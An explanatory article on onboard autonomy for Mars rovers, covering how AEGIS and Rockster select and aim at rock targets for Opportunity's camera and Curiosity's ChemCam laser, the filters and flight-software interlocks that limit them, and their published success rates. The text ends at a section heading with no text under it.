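# Limits and Safety Interlocks on Autonomous Science by Planetary Rovers

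## Why rovers make some decisions alone, and what limits them

A planetary rover is a wheeled robot that carries cameras and scientific instruments across the surface of another world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) runs two on Mars: Curiosity, which landed in Gale crater in August 2012, and Perseverance, which landed in Jezero crater in February 2021. An older rover, Opportunity, worked there from 2004 until 2018. People on Earth set the rovers' goals and write their plans, but onboard software now makes some choices, such as which rock to measure or which path to drive.

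The software that selects rocks is AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science). By JPL's count, it had selected 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance as of 11 May 2026. Self-driving is more advanced. According to figures in *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), Perseverance had driven about 32 of its 42 kilometres by December 2025 in the mode that steers around obstacles without help from Earth.

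### One set of commands a day

Mars Daily's *Perseverance rover completes landmark AI guided trek across Jezero rim* puts the average distance between Earth and Mars at about 225 million kilometres. A radio signal takes twelve and a half minutes to cover that distance, and the reply takes just as long, so nobody can steer a rover in real time. In practice, a team gets only one chance a day to send commands, although the delay alone would allow dozens of exchanges.

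The cycle starts when the rover takes pictures and sends them to an orbiter passing overhead, which relays them to Earth. Scientists study the pictures and choose what to measure, and engineers turn those choices into commands and check them. The team then transmits the finished set, called the uplink plan, early in the Martian day, when Earth is above the rover's horizon. A Martian day, or sol, lasts about 24 hours 40 minutes, and missions number their sols from landing. *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations* (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022) describes at most one such opportunity in a typical sol, and some plans have to last for several sols. The planning day opens with a meeting about the previous plan, and NASA assigns one member of the Perseverance team to record each decision and its reason for the people who take over the next day.

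A sol with a drive in it shows where the trouble lies. Gaines, Doran and colleagues (2017), in *A Case Study of Productivity Challenges in Mars Science Laboratory Operations*, reconstructed one from the commands for Curiosity's sol 780. In simplified form it runs like this:

| Part of the sol | What the rover does | What people on Earth can work with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uplink | Receives the new plan | Pictures of the place where the rover is standing |
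| Pre-drive science | Measures targets that people chose from those pictures | The same pictures |
| Drive | Moves to a new place | Nothing yet from the new place |
| Post-drive imaging | Photographs its new surroundings | Nothing yet from the new place |
| Main relay pass | Sends the new pictures to an orbiter | The new pictures, once they arrive |
| Rest of the sol and the night | Makes observations that need no chosen target, sleeps, sends more data | The new pictures, but no way to send commands |
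| Next uplink | Receives a plan with targets at the new place | The new pictures |

The team calls the main relay pass "decisional" because data sent in that pass reaches Earth in time for the next planning shift. Anything the rover records after the pass arrives too late to affect the next plan.

A rover may finish its drive in the early afternoon, with hours of daylight left and charge in its batteries, but have no targets at its new location. It can still do useful work, such as taking wide panoramas, photographing the sky and running analyses in its onboard laboratory (Francis and Estlin, 2018, *Automating Science on Mars*). Without onboard software, though, it cannot aim an instrument with a narrow field of view at a particular rock, because nobody has seen the rocks there yet.

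Office hours on Earth make the gap longer. The Curiosity team has worked only in the daytime for most of the mission, but a Martian day is about forty minutes longer than an Earth day, so the rover's schedule drifts against the team's. When the rover's pictures reach California late in the evening, the team doesn't start planning until the next morning, and by then the rover has started a sol without new commands. Gaines and colleagues call these "restricted sols" and found that they made up 41% of the mission. The team usually avoids driving on a restricted sol, because it would then have to plan the next sol for a place it had not seen.

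Gaines and colleagues also tried to measure the loss by reviewing three Curiosity campaigns, 67 sols in all. They counted 12 sols on which the team could make little progress because it lacked data after a drive. They estimated that the rover had enough spare energy and waking time for another 203 hours of work, or about three hours a sol. Software that picks rocks could not have recovered all of that time. Some went unused because planners could not write and check commands fast enough to fill a plan of several sols, and some because they had allowed generous margins for activities that then finished on time. The three campaigns were also weighted towards driving and remote measurement, which missing pictures would probably hinder most.

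The relay pattern may get worse. Gaines and colleagues expected newer orbiters to pass over at less regular times than the ageing ones they replace. On 20 November 2026, Wall (2026) reported in *Trouble at Mars* that Odyssey, one of the two orbiters in the sol 780 plan, had stopped its own science work because of a faulty reaction wheel (a spinning wheel that turns the spacecraft).

### The instruments and the damage they can do

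Most of these decisions concern instruments on the mast, a post on the rover's deck with a head that turns and tilts. The navigation cameras, or NavCams, are mounted there as a stereo pair, so software can compute the distance to a rock from the difference between their two views. Beside them is the telescope of a laser spectrometer, called ChemCam on Curiosity and succeeded by SuperCam on Perseverance. On Curiosity, the mast cameras and ChemCam all face the same way, so pointing a camera at the sky also points the telescope there.

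The laser instruments use laser-induced breakdown spectroscopy, or LIBS. A telescope focuses a laser pulse on the rock, briefly delivering more than 10 megawatts per square millimetre. Atoms fly off the surface in an excited state and emit light. Each element emits its own set of wavelengths, which a spectrometer measures to identify the elements in the rock. The method works on rocks up to about 7 metres away.

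SuperCam must be aimed precisely. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument on the Mars 2020 Perseverance* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) gives the size of one measurement point as 1 to 2 millimetres. An observation usually consists of a line or grid of these points, called a raster, which may span only a few centimetres. The telescope also needs a reasonable estimate of the distance to the target before its autofocus can start searching. A team that fires the laser in a fixed direction after a drive will often miss the rocks it hopes to hit.

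The other relevant instruments are on the robotic arm. Perseverance's arm reaches two metres from the front of the rover and ends in a turret that holds a drill, an X-ray instrument called PIXL and an ultraviolet one called SHERLOC. These work at close range, so operators or the rover's software must move the heavy turret close to a rough surface without hitting it.

Nobody can repair a rover on Mars, and several ordinary actions could damage one. Aiming a telescope is one of them, because a telescope concentrates sunlight. If ChemCam's focus is in the wrong position, the Sun can damage the optics within seconds and leave the instrument with fewer capabilities, according to Peret, Gasnault and colleagues (2023), in *Operations approach for keeping the Mars Science Laboratory ChemCam instrument safe*. This can happen even when the target is a rock on the ground, if the Sun is low behind it.

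The laser can damage the rover. It leaves small pits in the titanium plate that the SuperCam team uses for calibration, and would presumably do more damage to cables or lenses. Raymond Francis, one of the engineers behind AEGIS, described the resulting rule as "don't shoot the rover" in Government Executive (2017), which put the power of a ChemCam pulse at more than a million watts.

Collisions are another limit. Scientists wanted SHERLOC to examine the cone of debris around a drill hole. Maimone and colleagues explain that facing the instrument squarely at the cone's sloping side would often have pushed other parts of the turret into the ground.

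The most common bad outcome is much milder. The laser misses the rock or the telescope is out of focus, and the mission wastes time and energy on poor data, but nothing breaks. The limits in the rover systems sensibly treat the risk of wasting a quarter of an hour differently from the risk of ruining a telescope.

### Preferences, filters and interlocks

Suppose Perseverance has just finished a drive. AEGIS takes a NavCam picture, called the source image, and finds a dozen rocks in it. Three kinds of limit then affect what the laser will hit.

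Scientists have told AEGIS in advance to favour pale bedrock. This preference affects how the software ranks rocks but does not rule any out. If only dark loose stones are in view, AEGIS can still select one, and the scientists get a measurement they wanted less. Such preferences belong to the target profile, the settings that the team can change with every uplink.

One of the dozen rocks is a slab of pale bedrock 9 metres away. The laser cannot usefully reach that far, so AEGIS filters out the slab before ranking, however pale it is. Other filters remove rocks that are too small to hold a raster or whose distance the software could not estimate well. If no rocks remain, AEGIS selects nothing and the rover skips the measurement.

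Suppose a mistaken command tells the rover to fire its laser while the telescope points at the rover's own arm. The flight software, which runs the rover and checks each command before carrying it out, blocks the shot through a safeguard called an interlock. The interlock depends only on where the beam would go, so it works the same way whether the command came from AEGIS or from an engineer who typed the wrong angle. Francis and colleagues describe it as covering the rover and a margin of space around it.

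A filter and an interlock can guard against the same danger. AEGIS filters out any rock if the laser beam would hit the rover on the way to it, even though the flight software would block the shot anyway. After the filter removes a rock, AEGIS moves on to the next candidate and the laser measures that one instead, but when an interlock blocks a command, the rover loses some or all of the observation. The interlock is there in case the filter has a bug.

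### What a refusal costs

An interlock can simply refuse a command because a parked rover is safe when it does nothing. It stands on six wheels and needs no steering to stay upright. If the flight software on Ingenuity, the small helicopter that Perseverance carried to Mars, had refused a rotor command in mid-air, the helicopter would have crashed. A rover can usually wait for people to work out what went wrong. In November 2026 an antenna problem had halted Perseverance's science, and Wall reported that the team hoped to resume by the end of the month.

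Stopping is not always safe, because the rover may stop in a bad position. If the mast stops while ChemCam's telescope is pointing at the sky, the Sun may later move into view, so the instrument's rules have to account for where the Sun will be as well as where it is. A rover that stops halfway up a sandy slope is in a worse position than one that never set out.

Even when a rover refuses a command safely, the mission loses time. The team learns of the refusal only when the data comes down, and can respond at the next uplink at the earliest. If the plan then sends the rover onward, the rock stays unmeasured. Drives that end early lose more time. Of the 67 sols that Gaines and colleagues examined, 13 went to unplanned extra drives, in some cases because an earlier drive had hit a fault and stopped short. Curiosity's planners therefore test each observation near the sky against the Sun rules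 before they send it. Peret and colleagues say the aim is to avoid using time on Mars for activities that people could have predicted would fail.

Limits should not be as tight as possible, because a rover that refuses too readily does little science, even though refusing is safe. People loosen limits when they have evidence. For example, the Perseverance team ran thousands of simulations and then raised the rover's tilt limit to 24 degrees so that it could cope with steeper ground (Verma, 2026, *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*).

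### Four questions about any rover system

The systems on these rovers differ a good deal, and four questions bring out the differences.

People set all of the limits, but different people set different ones, and some take longer to set than others. A scientist can change a preference for pale rock overnight, while the tilt limit took an engineering campaign to set.

Sometimes only a person with a checklist enforces these limits. Perseverance has "flight rules" that restrict how operators may use the rover, and Verma and colleagues describe command-writing tools built to comply with them. Planners also draw keep-out zones on the map for AutoNav, the self-driving software, to cover hazards that the rover's cameras cannot detect. Other limits are built into the autonomous software or the flight software, so they still work if everybody on Earth has made the same mistake.

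An earlier decision can become outdated when the rover or its arm moves, because AEGIS checks a rock against their positions at one moment. If the rover then drives, the rock lies in a different direction. If the arm moves, it may come between the telescope and the rock. Human planners face the same problem, so they avoid driving after the relay pass that carries the pictures for their next plan, since the pictures would show a place the rover had left.

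Engineers do much of the system's testing on a Vehicle System Testbed, a near-complete duplicate of the rover that stays at JPL. Software simulations are cheaper, but the duplicate has real motors and cameras, so it can expose faults in how code and hardware work together. Perseverance's duplicate is called OPTIMISM, and JPL's *NASA Readies Perseverance Mars Rover's Earthly Twin* describes its outdoor test ground, the Mars Yard, as a field of red dirt strewn with rocks. Engineers use OPTIMISM to try out hardware and software before they send commands to Mars, and JPL's *Twin of NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Begins Terrain Tests* adds that the trials may reveal unexpected problems.

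Engineers cannot test everything on a duplicate rover on Earth, so they continue testing after the software arrives. They installed AEGIS on Curiosity in October 2015, after trials on that rover's testbed. According to Francis and Estlin, the engineers let it process images and select targets under various conditions for the next few months, and expanded what it was allowed to do in steps until it could point ChemCam and fire the laser.

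## Opportunity: how scientists' settings steer the choice of a rock

AEGIS first ran on Opportunity, where it aimed a camera rather than a laser. It grew out of a larger research system at JPL, OASIS (Onboard Autonomous Science Investigation System), whose designers wanted a rover to react to a promising rock during a drive.

*OASIS* (Castano, Estlin and colleagues, 2007) describes tests on the research rover FIDO in the Mars Yard. As FIDO drove, the software searched pictures from its hazard cameras for pale rocks. Most rocks in the yard are dark, so the engineers had brought in some white ones. When the software found one, it raised a "science alert", and a planning program checked whether the rover had the time and energy for an extra photograph on top of its other jobs. If it did, the program changed the plan. Over ten runs FIDO passed 40 of the target rocks. The software missed six and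 raised no false alarms.

AEGIS went to Mars without the planner. Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues (2012) say in *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover* that they left it out because it needed too much computing. The planner had run on a 2.5 GHz processor in the FIDO tests, but Opportunity's processor ran at 20 MHz. Without the planner, AEGIS could still choose the rock, but people on Earth had to set aside time, power and memory for the photograph before each run. This allowance went unused if AEGIS found nothing to photograph.

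Engineers uploaded AEGIS in December 2009. They didn't have the money or time to build a new version of the flight software, so they wrote AEGIS as a separate module that the rover loaded before each use. To start it, they reused a command from a program that detects dust devils. That command had 33 slots for settings, and everything scientists might want to specify had to fit into them.

AEGIS used the Pancam, Opportunity's panoramic colour camera. Mini-TES, an infrared spectrometer with a field of view about a degree across, would also have suited AEGIS, but it had stopped working. A badly aimed Pancam picture wastes some data volume but does no damage, so Opportunity was a low-risk place to start.

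### From one picture to the next

A run usually starts at the end of a drive. The team has already chosen where the NavCam will point, normally towards ground where rocks are likely. The camera takes a 45-degree-wide source image, and a program called Rockster outlines the possible rocks in it. AEGIS measures each outline, removes those that the scientists have ruled out, scores the rest and selects the highest-scoring one.

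AEGIS then aims at the centre of the largest circle that fits inside the rock's outline. That point always lies on the rock, whereas the average position of a crescent-shaped outline might lie on the sand beside it.

A single greyscale picture gives the direction of the rock but not its distance, and the rover needs both to centre the Pancam. A second program, Visual Target Tracking, takes a stereo pair of pictures and computes where the point lies in space. If it succeeds, the mast turns and the Pancam photographs the rock through a set of colour filters that the team picked beforehand. The usual picture is a quarter of a full frame and only 4 degrees wide, so there is less data to send to Earth, but it can easily miss the rock if the aim is poor.

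### How Rockster finds a rock

Michael Burl wrote Rockster (Rock Segmentation Through Edge Regrouping). It treats anything with a closed outline in a greyscale image as a rock, and it builds the outlines in four stages.

1. **Edges.** Rockster computes how sharply the brightness changes at every point in the picture. Where the change is sharpest, it links neighbouring points into lines.
2. **Splitting.** Many of these lines do not belong to the outline of a rock. Some follow the horizon, and others follow markings on a rock's face or ripples in the sand. Rockster cuts the lines into gently curving fragments, with further cuts where one line runs into another to form a T.
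3. **Gap-filling.** Dust or poor contrast can break an outline. If the ends of two fragments lie within a set distance of each other, Rockster joins them.
4. **Regrouping.** Rockster floods the background, much as the fill tool in a paint program does. The flood stops at closed outlines, and the areas it cannot enter become the candidate rocks.

This reduces millions of pixels to a few hundred outlines at most, according to Mobility Engineering's *Memory-Efficient Onboard Rock Segmentation* (2013). The method also works on outcrop, which is bedrock exposed at the surface, because outcrop usually differs from the soil in brightness. A detector that searches stereo images for raised objects would tend to miss outcrop, which often lies flush with the soil. Small craters and shadows also have closed outlines, so the method can produce false detections.

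Engineers can adjust how readily Rockster accepts an outline. They usually ran it in a strict mode for AEGIS, which reports fewer false rocks but also misses more real ones. This makes sense when the rover will photograph only one target. If a picture shows fifty rocks and Rockster misses twenty, AEGIS still has thirty to choose from, and the scientists will probably get something close to what they wanted. But if Rockster reports one patch of shadow as a rock and the shadow scores highest, the observation is lost. Someone counting the rocks in a landscape would want a more lenient setting.

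### What AEGIS measures

Once it has the outlines, AEGIS turns each one into a list of numbers:

| Property | How AEGIS computes it |
| --- | --- |
| Brightness | Average grey level of the pixels inside the outline |
| Texture, roughly | How much those grey levels vary |
| Size | Number of pixels, radius of the largest circle that fits inside, or length of the best-fitting ellipse |
| Elongation | How stretched the best-fitting ellipse is |
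| Ruggedness | Perimeter squared, divided by area |
| Position | Where the outline lies in the picture |

The ruggedness score doesn't depend on size. Any circle scores about 12.6 and any square scores 16, while a jagged outline scores higher because it has more edge for the same area.

These numbers describe how a rock looks in the image, so they reflect its actual properties only indirectly. A pale rock in shadow, for example, looks dark. On Opportunity, AEGIS also had no distances for the source image, so it measured size in pixels. When scientists asked for "large" rocks, a cobble near the wheels could count as larger than a distant boulder.

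### The ranking formula

AEGIS combines the measured properties into one score, f, for each rock. Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, in *Automated Targeting for the MSL Rover ChemCam Spectrometer*, give the general form, which accepts any number of properties:

f = β₁α₁x₁ + β₂α₂x₂ + … + βₙαₙxₙ

Each x is the value of one property, such as size. The α beside it is +1 if scientists prefer high values and −1 if they prefer low ones. The β is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the property matters.

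Early versions of AEGIS also accepted any number of properties, but engineers shortened the formula for Opportunity. The borrowed command had too few slots for a long list, so scientists could name only two properties, and only the second had an adjustable weight:

f = α₁x₁ + βα₂x₂

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Mars. The example scales both size and brightness from 0 to 1, because the weights would mean little if size values were in the hundreds and brightness values were not. The scientists want large, bright rocks, so both αs are +1.

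| Rock | Size | Brightness | Score if size has weight 1.0 and brightness 0.5 | Score if size has weight 0.5 and brightness 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.90 + 0.15 = **1.05** | 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.50 + 0.40 = 0.90 | 0.25 + 0.80 = **1.05** |

AEGIS selects A with the first pair of weights and B with the second, although the rocks and the picture are the same. The scientists have changed only which property they consider more important. On Opportunity, they would get the second result by naming brightness first and giving size a β of 0.5.

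Now suppose A lies in the left half of the picture, and the team goes back to the first pair of weights but tells AEGIS to search only the right half. Rockster never outlines A, so A cannot win under any weights, and AEGIS selects B with a score of 0.90. Opportunity's team could use rectangular search areas like this one to leave out the rover's arm or wheel tracks.

Filters have a similar effect, and scientists set one by naming a property and a threshold. The formula cannot exclude a rock for a low value in one property, because a high value in the other can make up for it. With the first pair of weights, a rock of size 1.0 and brightness 0, the darkest on the scale, would score 1.00 and beat B, so scientists who want to rule out dark rocks need a filter.

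Another optional check excludes parts of the rover that appear in the picture. AEGIS projects a simple model of the solar panels and the main antenna into the picture and discards any outline that touches them. Without this check, AEGIS would mistake many parts of the panels for rocks, since the panels are full of sharp edges and closed shapes.

The score has no pass mark, so AEGIS will select even a poor candidate if filtering leaves nothing better.

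### Limits on memory and time

AEGIS shared Opportunity's computer with the software that kept the rover running. Engineers allowed AEGIS less than 4 MB of the computer's 128 MB of working memory, and each source image took up more than 1 MB. The original detector needed 64 MB, so they had to rework it heavily to make it fit.

Computing time was also limited. A note in NASA Tech Briefs' *Automatic Rock Detection and Mapping from HiRISE Imagery* (2008) says Rockster could process a picture in about one second on a desktop workstation. Estlin and colleagues explain that a calculation that takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer could take tens of minutes on Mars. Rockster smooths each picture first, which leaves fewer edges to follow. AEGIS ran inside the part of the flight software that handles driving, which already did heavy image processing at a low enough priority for urgent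 tasks to meet their deadlines.

Nobody could know in advance how long a given picture would take to analyze, so operators set a maximum duration for each run or a clock time by which it had to end. AEGIS checked the time as it worked. If it came close to the deadline, it stopped searching and selected nothing, and the rover carried on with its plan. Rockster kept its own count of the memory and computing steps it had used and could end the run in the same way.

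The time limit let planners schedule a program of unpredictable length between events at fixed times. Without it, the rover might still be searching for rocks when an orbiter passed overhead to collect the day's data. That could be a much greater loss than the photograph scientists missed when a run ended early.

### Sixteen runs on Mars

The first complete run took place on sol 2172, 4 March 2010, near a crater named Concepción. The scientists asked for large, dark rocks. An earlier paper with the same title, by Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues (2010), gives the formula for this preference as the radius of the inscribed circle minus 0.5 times the brightness. The source image showed more than 50 rocks, SpaceNews reported, and AEGIS selected a layered one about the size of a football. The impact that formed the crater had probably thrown it out. The Pancam then photographed the rock through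 13 filters. JPL's *First Image from a Mars Rover Choosing a Target* calls this the first observation of a target that a spacecraft on Mars had selected for itself.

Estlin and colleagues list sixteen runs up to sol 2550, in March 2011. AEGIS sent back the positions of its best candidates, ten at most, and the engineers checked what each one was.

| Result | Runs | Sols |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All or nearly all candidates were loose rocks or outcrop | 10 | 2138, 2172, 2221, 2247, 2278, 2290, 2304, 2312, 2313, 2550 |
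| The top candidate was not a rock | 3 | 2204, 2325, 2428 |
| The picture showed mainly soil and AEGIS found no targets | 2 | 2332, 2407 |
| AEGIS reached its time limit | 1 | 2292 |

In the ten good runs, 96 of the 97 candidates were rock, and the other was a dark patch of soil. Two of those runs produced no Pancam picture because the preceding drive had ended in an error, and AEGIS could not move the mast after such an error.

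In the last run, on sol 2550, AEGIS found several large boulders that interested the scientists. The Pancam photographed AEGIS's top choice in colour the same day, so the team could spend more of the next sol on driving and other work.

All three wrong choices came from pictures with no significant rocks in them. On sol 2204 a drive had stopped early, mid-turn, and the NavCam photographed the rover's own wheel tracks where the team had expected none. AEGIS listed ten pieces of churned-up soil as candidates. Some scientists might have welcomed these targets, since Opportunity had made discoveries in soil that its wheels had disturbed, but nobody had asked for them. On sol 2325 the top candidate was some cable fittings on the rover's deck, which stuck out slightly beyond the model that AEGIS used to mask the rover. On sol 2428 the team had allowed candidates smaller than 25 pixels, and AEGIS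 selected a speck near the horizon.

The missing pass mark probably explains this pattern. In a rocky scene, a false outline has to outscore dozens of real rocks to be selected, but on bare soil it may be the only candidate. AEGIS correctly returned nothing for two of the five pictures that showed mainly soil and selected a false target in the other three. The team changed the settings afterwards to prevent a repeat. Pointing a camera at a cable does no harm, but the same mistake would matter more with a laser.

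Sixteen runs make a small sample, and the people who built AEGIS judged the results. They report no comparison with a Pancam aimed blind on the same sols, so the runs show that AEGIS could usually find a suitable rock but not how much better it did than chance. NASA named AEGIS its Software of the Year for 2011, and according to JPL, Opportunity used it from 2010 to 2018.

### What the settings cannot express

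Scientists could set Opportunity to look for large, dark or round rocks, but not medium-sized ones, because α in the formula can only favor more or less of a property. OASIS had been more flexible, since scientists could point to a rock that the system had already found and have it give priority to similar rocks.

The scientists also could not ask for "anything unusual", because the formula scores each rock only from its own measurements. To recognize an unusual rock, the software needs some record of what is normal, drawn from the other rocks around it or from those the rover passed last week. With a weight on brightness, the software will find a very dark rock, but only if someone on Earth has thought to ask for dark rocks.

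OASIS had three methods for finding novel rocks. The simplest sorted the rocks seen so far into groups with similar properties and measured how far a new rock lay from the centre of the nearest group. The second estimated how probable a rock was, given the earlier ones. The third drew a boundary around the properties of the earlier rocks and favoured any new rock that fell well outside it. OASIS could also pick a typical rock from each group, so that common types did not crowd out rare ones. Opportunity's version of AEGIS kept only the ranking by properties that scientists had specified in advance.

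JPL researchers have continued to treat novelty as a separate problem. In *Scientist-Guided Autonomy for Self-Reliant Rovers*, Doran, Rebbapragada and colleagues (2017) tested two algorithms on NavCam images, hoping to find features such as meteorites and mineral veins. One, DEMUD, builds a model of the data it has processed and flags items that fit the model badly. It then adds each flagged item to the model, so that a second example no longer counts as new. The other, an isolation forest, repeatedly divides the data at random and counts how many divisions it takes to separate each item from the rest, with unusual items needing fewer.

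A request for unusual targets would also be harder to keep within bounds. When scientists ask for large, dark rocks, they can check whether AEGIS chose one. With a novelty detector, they would have no such description to check against, and the rover itself is often the most unusual thing in a Martian landscape. Such a detector would probably have given the cable fittings of sol 2325 a very high score.

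## Curiosity: selecting rocks for a laser before anyone on Earth has seen them

Before AEGIS, the Curiosity team sometimes took "blind" ChemCam shots in the hours after a drive. They set the telescope's angle relative to the rover in advance, and the laser hit whatever was there. "Half the time it would just hit soil," Raymond Francis said in NASA JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017). Soil measurements were of some use, but the scientists mostly wanted to measure rock.

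AEGIS took over this job in May 2016. Its first routine run was on sol 1343, and the plan for sol 1347 used it again to find "a nice patch of bedrock", as a team member put it in NASA's *Sols 1346-1347*. NASA JPL published a typical case from sol 1400, in which Curiosity drove about 13 metres and took a NavCam picture a few minutes later. AEGIS chose a target in the picture, and ChemCam measured it.

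### What a laser needs that a camera does not

ChemCam's laser measures a spot about half a millimetre across, whereas pictures from Opportunity's Pancam were 4 degrees wide. The laser also reaches only about 7 metres, so AEGIS needs the distance to each rock before it selects one.

On Curiosity, AEGIS uses a stereo pair of images, so it can reject rocks beyond that range before ranking the rest. It can also estimate a rock's true size, whereas Opportunity's version could measure size only in pixels. The team usually sets a minimum size because very small outlines are often false detections.

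Another filter removes any candidate target that overlaps the rover. Opportunity had a simpler version of this check, but Curiosity's large arm can be in many positions. *Developing Autonomous Science Technology for the MSL Rover Mission* (Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, 2015) describes a jointed model of the rover that follows its current configuration. AEGIS also enlarges each candidate by the size of the planned raster before checking for overlap. If the centre of a pebble appears a centimetre clear of the arm and the raster extends two centimetres to each side, the first shot might be harmless, but later ones would hit the arm unless the flight software refused them. AEGIS has separate rules to keep the telescope away from the Sun.

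The ranking works as it did on Opportunity, but it is no longer limited to two properties. Scientists can also give AEGIS several target profiles for one run and have it filter and rank the same candidates more than once.

### What the team decides in advance

A run takes four to eight commands, plus those for the laser measurement itself. In them, the team decides:

- where the NavCam points for the source image
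- which candidates AEGIS removes and how it ranks the others
- how many of the top-ranked targets ChemCam measures
- the layout of the raster and the sequence of measurements on each target

AEGIS selects which rocks to measure and exactly where to place the raster on each one. It finds a centre point as it did on Opportunity, then calculates where the first shot must land to centre the raster there.

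The team has to choose the direction of the source image before the rover arrives. If the camera ends up facing a patch of sand, the software cannot select bedrock, whatever ranking formula it uses.

Estlin and colleagues had expected ChemCam to measure the top three to five targets in each run. *Novelty-Driven Onboard Targeting for Mars Rovers* (Wagstaff, Francis and colleagues, 2020) reports that it usually measures one or two, because the rover's resources are limited.

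Selecting a target takes four to eight minutes, including the picture and the stereo calculation, as Francis, Estlin and colleagues report in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument*. If ChemCam fires soon after the drive, the results often reach Earth in time for the next planning shift.

### Correcting the aim at something people chose

AEGIS also performs pointing refinement on Curiosity. In this mode, scientists have already seen the rock and picked a feature on it, and AEGIS only corrects the aim.

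The corrections are small enough that engineers give them in milliradians. One milliradian is about 0.06 degrees, which spans 3 millimetres at a distance of 3 metres. JPL puts the mast's typical pointing uncertainty at about 2 milliradians. Slack in the motors, temperature changes, the rover settling on the ground and errors in the stereo measurements all contribute to it. The points in a raster are often only 1 to 2 milliradians apart, so the aim can be off by the distance between two points, or more.

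If a vein 3 millimetres wide runs vertically down a rock 3 metres away, the team might order a three-by-three grid of points 1 milliradian apart, with the middle column aimed at the vein. If the mast points 2 milliradians too far to one side, the columns land 3, 6 and 9 millimetres from the centre of the vein. The vein extends only 1.5 millimetres from its centre, so all nine points miss. ChemCam still returns a good measurement, but of the surrounding rock.

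Francis and Estlin explain that Curiosity has found many veins of calcium sulphate, which are common targets for its ChemCam laser. The veins are often less than 5 millimetres wide and preserve evidence about the chemistry of ancient water in Gale crater. To hit one, the team on Earth often had to photograph it with the Remote Micro-Imager (RMI), the camera that looks through ChemCam's telescope, then measure the pointing error and send a correction in the next plan. Sometimes they had to repeat this over several days, and if the rover drove away first, they lost the chance to hit the vein.

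With pointing refinement, the rover does this within one observation:

1. The mast turns to the position that the team commanded, and the RMI takes a picture.
2. Rockster outlines the features in the picture. At this scale they are usually veins or small lumps in the rock.
3. AEGIS ranks the features by the team's settings, which often favour bright veins.
4. The mast moves slightly to centre the raster on the top-ranked feature, and ChemCam fires.

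This adds 90 to 100 seconds to an observation, by Francis and colleagues' figures. It also leaves AEGIS much less to decide:

| | Target selection after a drive | Pointing refinement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the rock | AEGIS | People |
| What people have seen beforehand | Nothing taken from the new position | The rock and the feature they want |
| Picture that AEGIS searches | NavCam | RMI, about 20 milliradians across |
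| Where the laser may end up | Any suitable rock in the picture within 7 metres | Within 3 centimetres of the commanded aim, for a rock 3 metres away |
| Who chooses the raster | People | People |

The width of the picture sets the limit of 3 centimetres, because AEGIS cannot select something that the RMI has not photographed. AEGIS could still centre the raster on the wrong vein if two bright ones ran through the same small area. The scientists would then measure a neighbouring vein on the rock they had chosen. A wrong choice after a drive can put the laser on a different rock metres away, or on no rock at all.

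The team can also combine the two modes. AEGIS first picks a rock in a NavCam picture, then takes an RMI picture of the rock and searches that picture for a small feature. Because people choose neither the rock nor the feature, the combined mode doesn't have the tight limits of refinement alone.

Francis calls refinement "pointing insurance". The Curiosity team used it only twice in the first year, according to NASA JPL. By March 2018, Francis and Estlin reported that every run had improved the aim and that some had kept ChemCam from missing its target. They don't give the number of runs, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

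### How often AEGIS finds the requested rock

The evidence for target selection is better. It comes mainly from *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (Francis et al., 2017), which covers 54 uses between 13 May 2016 and 7 April 2017.

The scientists mostly asked for bedrock of the Murray formation, a mudstone that may have formed in lakes. Emspak (2017), in *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets*, explains that they wanted to know whether its chemistry changed along the rover's route, so they needed many measurements of the same kind of rock at different places. AEGIS suits this task because the request is simple and people don't have to evaluate each rock individually.

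Over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, AEGIS chose the preferred material more than 93% of the time, compared with the about 24% its developers expected without intelligent targeting. All the observations produced usable chemical data, presumably including those of less desirable targets.

About fifty selection runs are enough to show a large difference, but at a 93% success rate they include only a handful of misses. The 24% for blind aiming is an expected rate, not the result of an experiment that alternated AEGIS with blind shots. Neither point changes the conclusion much. Even if blind aiming had done twice as well as expected, it would have reached only 48%.

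JPL also gives figures for the first four years, sols 1343 to 2830:

| Period and measure | AEGIS | Blind aiming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First year: preferred material | Over 93% | About 24% |
| First four years: preferred material | Over 86% | Under 20% |
| First four years: any outcrop or rock | Over 90% | Under 40% |

The four-year figures include the first year, so AEGIS probably did somewhat worse in the later years. The rate for blind aiming also fell, which suggests that the terrain had less of the preferred material. In both periods AEGIS found that material about four times as often as blind aiming did. The last row shows how little rock a fixed aim would have found.

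Curiosity's scientists have used AEGIS steadily. It had selected over 130 targets by March 2018, over 250 by 2020, and 596 by May 2026, an average of about sixty a year. These counts don't measure the quality of the choices, but the scientists have to request each run, and they have kept doing so.

### Two versions of the increase in data

ChemCam has also collected more data since AEGIS arrived, although the published figures disagree about how much. JPL gives a rise from 255 to 311 laser shots per sol, which it credits to a 2023 paper by Verma. It calls this a 25% increase, but the increase works out to 22%. *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously* (Yirka, 2017), which reports on the 2017 paper, gives a rise from 256 to 327 shots a day, or 28%.

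The starting values are almost the same, so the difference comes from the period after AEGIS arrived. The lower figure may average over more years. JPL's 25% matches neither pair, and the numbers JPL prints beside it work out to 22%.

The unit also causes confusion. Yirka describes the figures as ChemCam "targeting", and *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (2023) calls them "collections per sol", but the figures make sense only as counts of single laser pulses. ChemCam fires about 30 pulses at each point, according to *Origin and composition of three heterolithic boulder- and cobble-bearing deposits*, so a grid of nine points takes about 270. JPL's figures therefore amount to a rise from between eight and nine points a sol to a little over ten, which is a useful gain but far short of 50 or 70 extra rocks a day.

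A before-and-after comparison also can't show that AEGIS caused the whole rise, because the terrain, the rover's power supply and the mix of driving and science changed too. One would still expect some increase, since AEGIS lets the rover make targeted measurements at times when it previously couldn't.

### Is blind aiming the right comparison?

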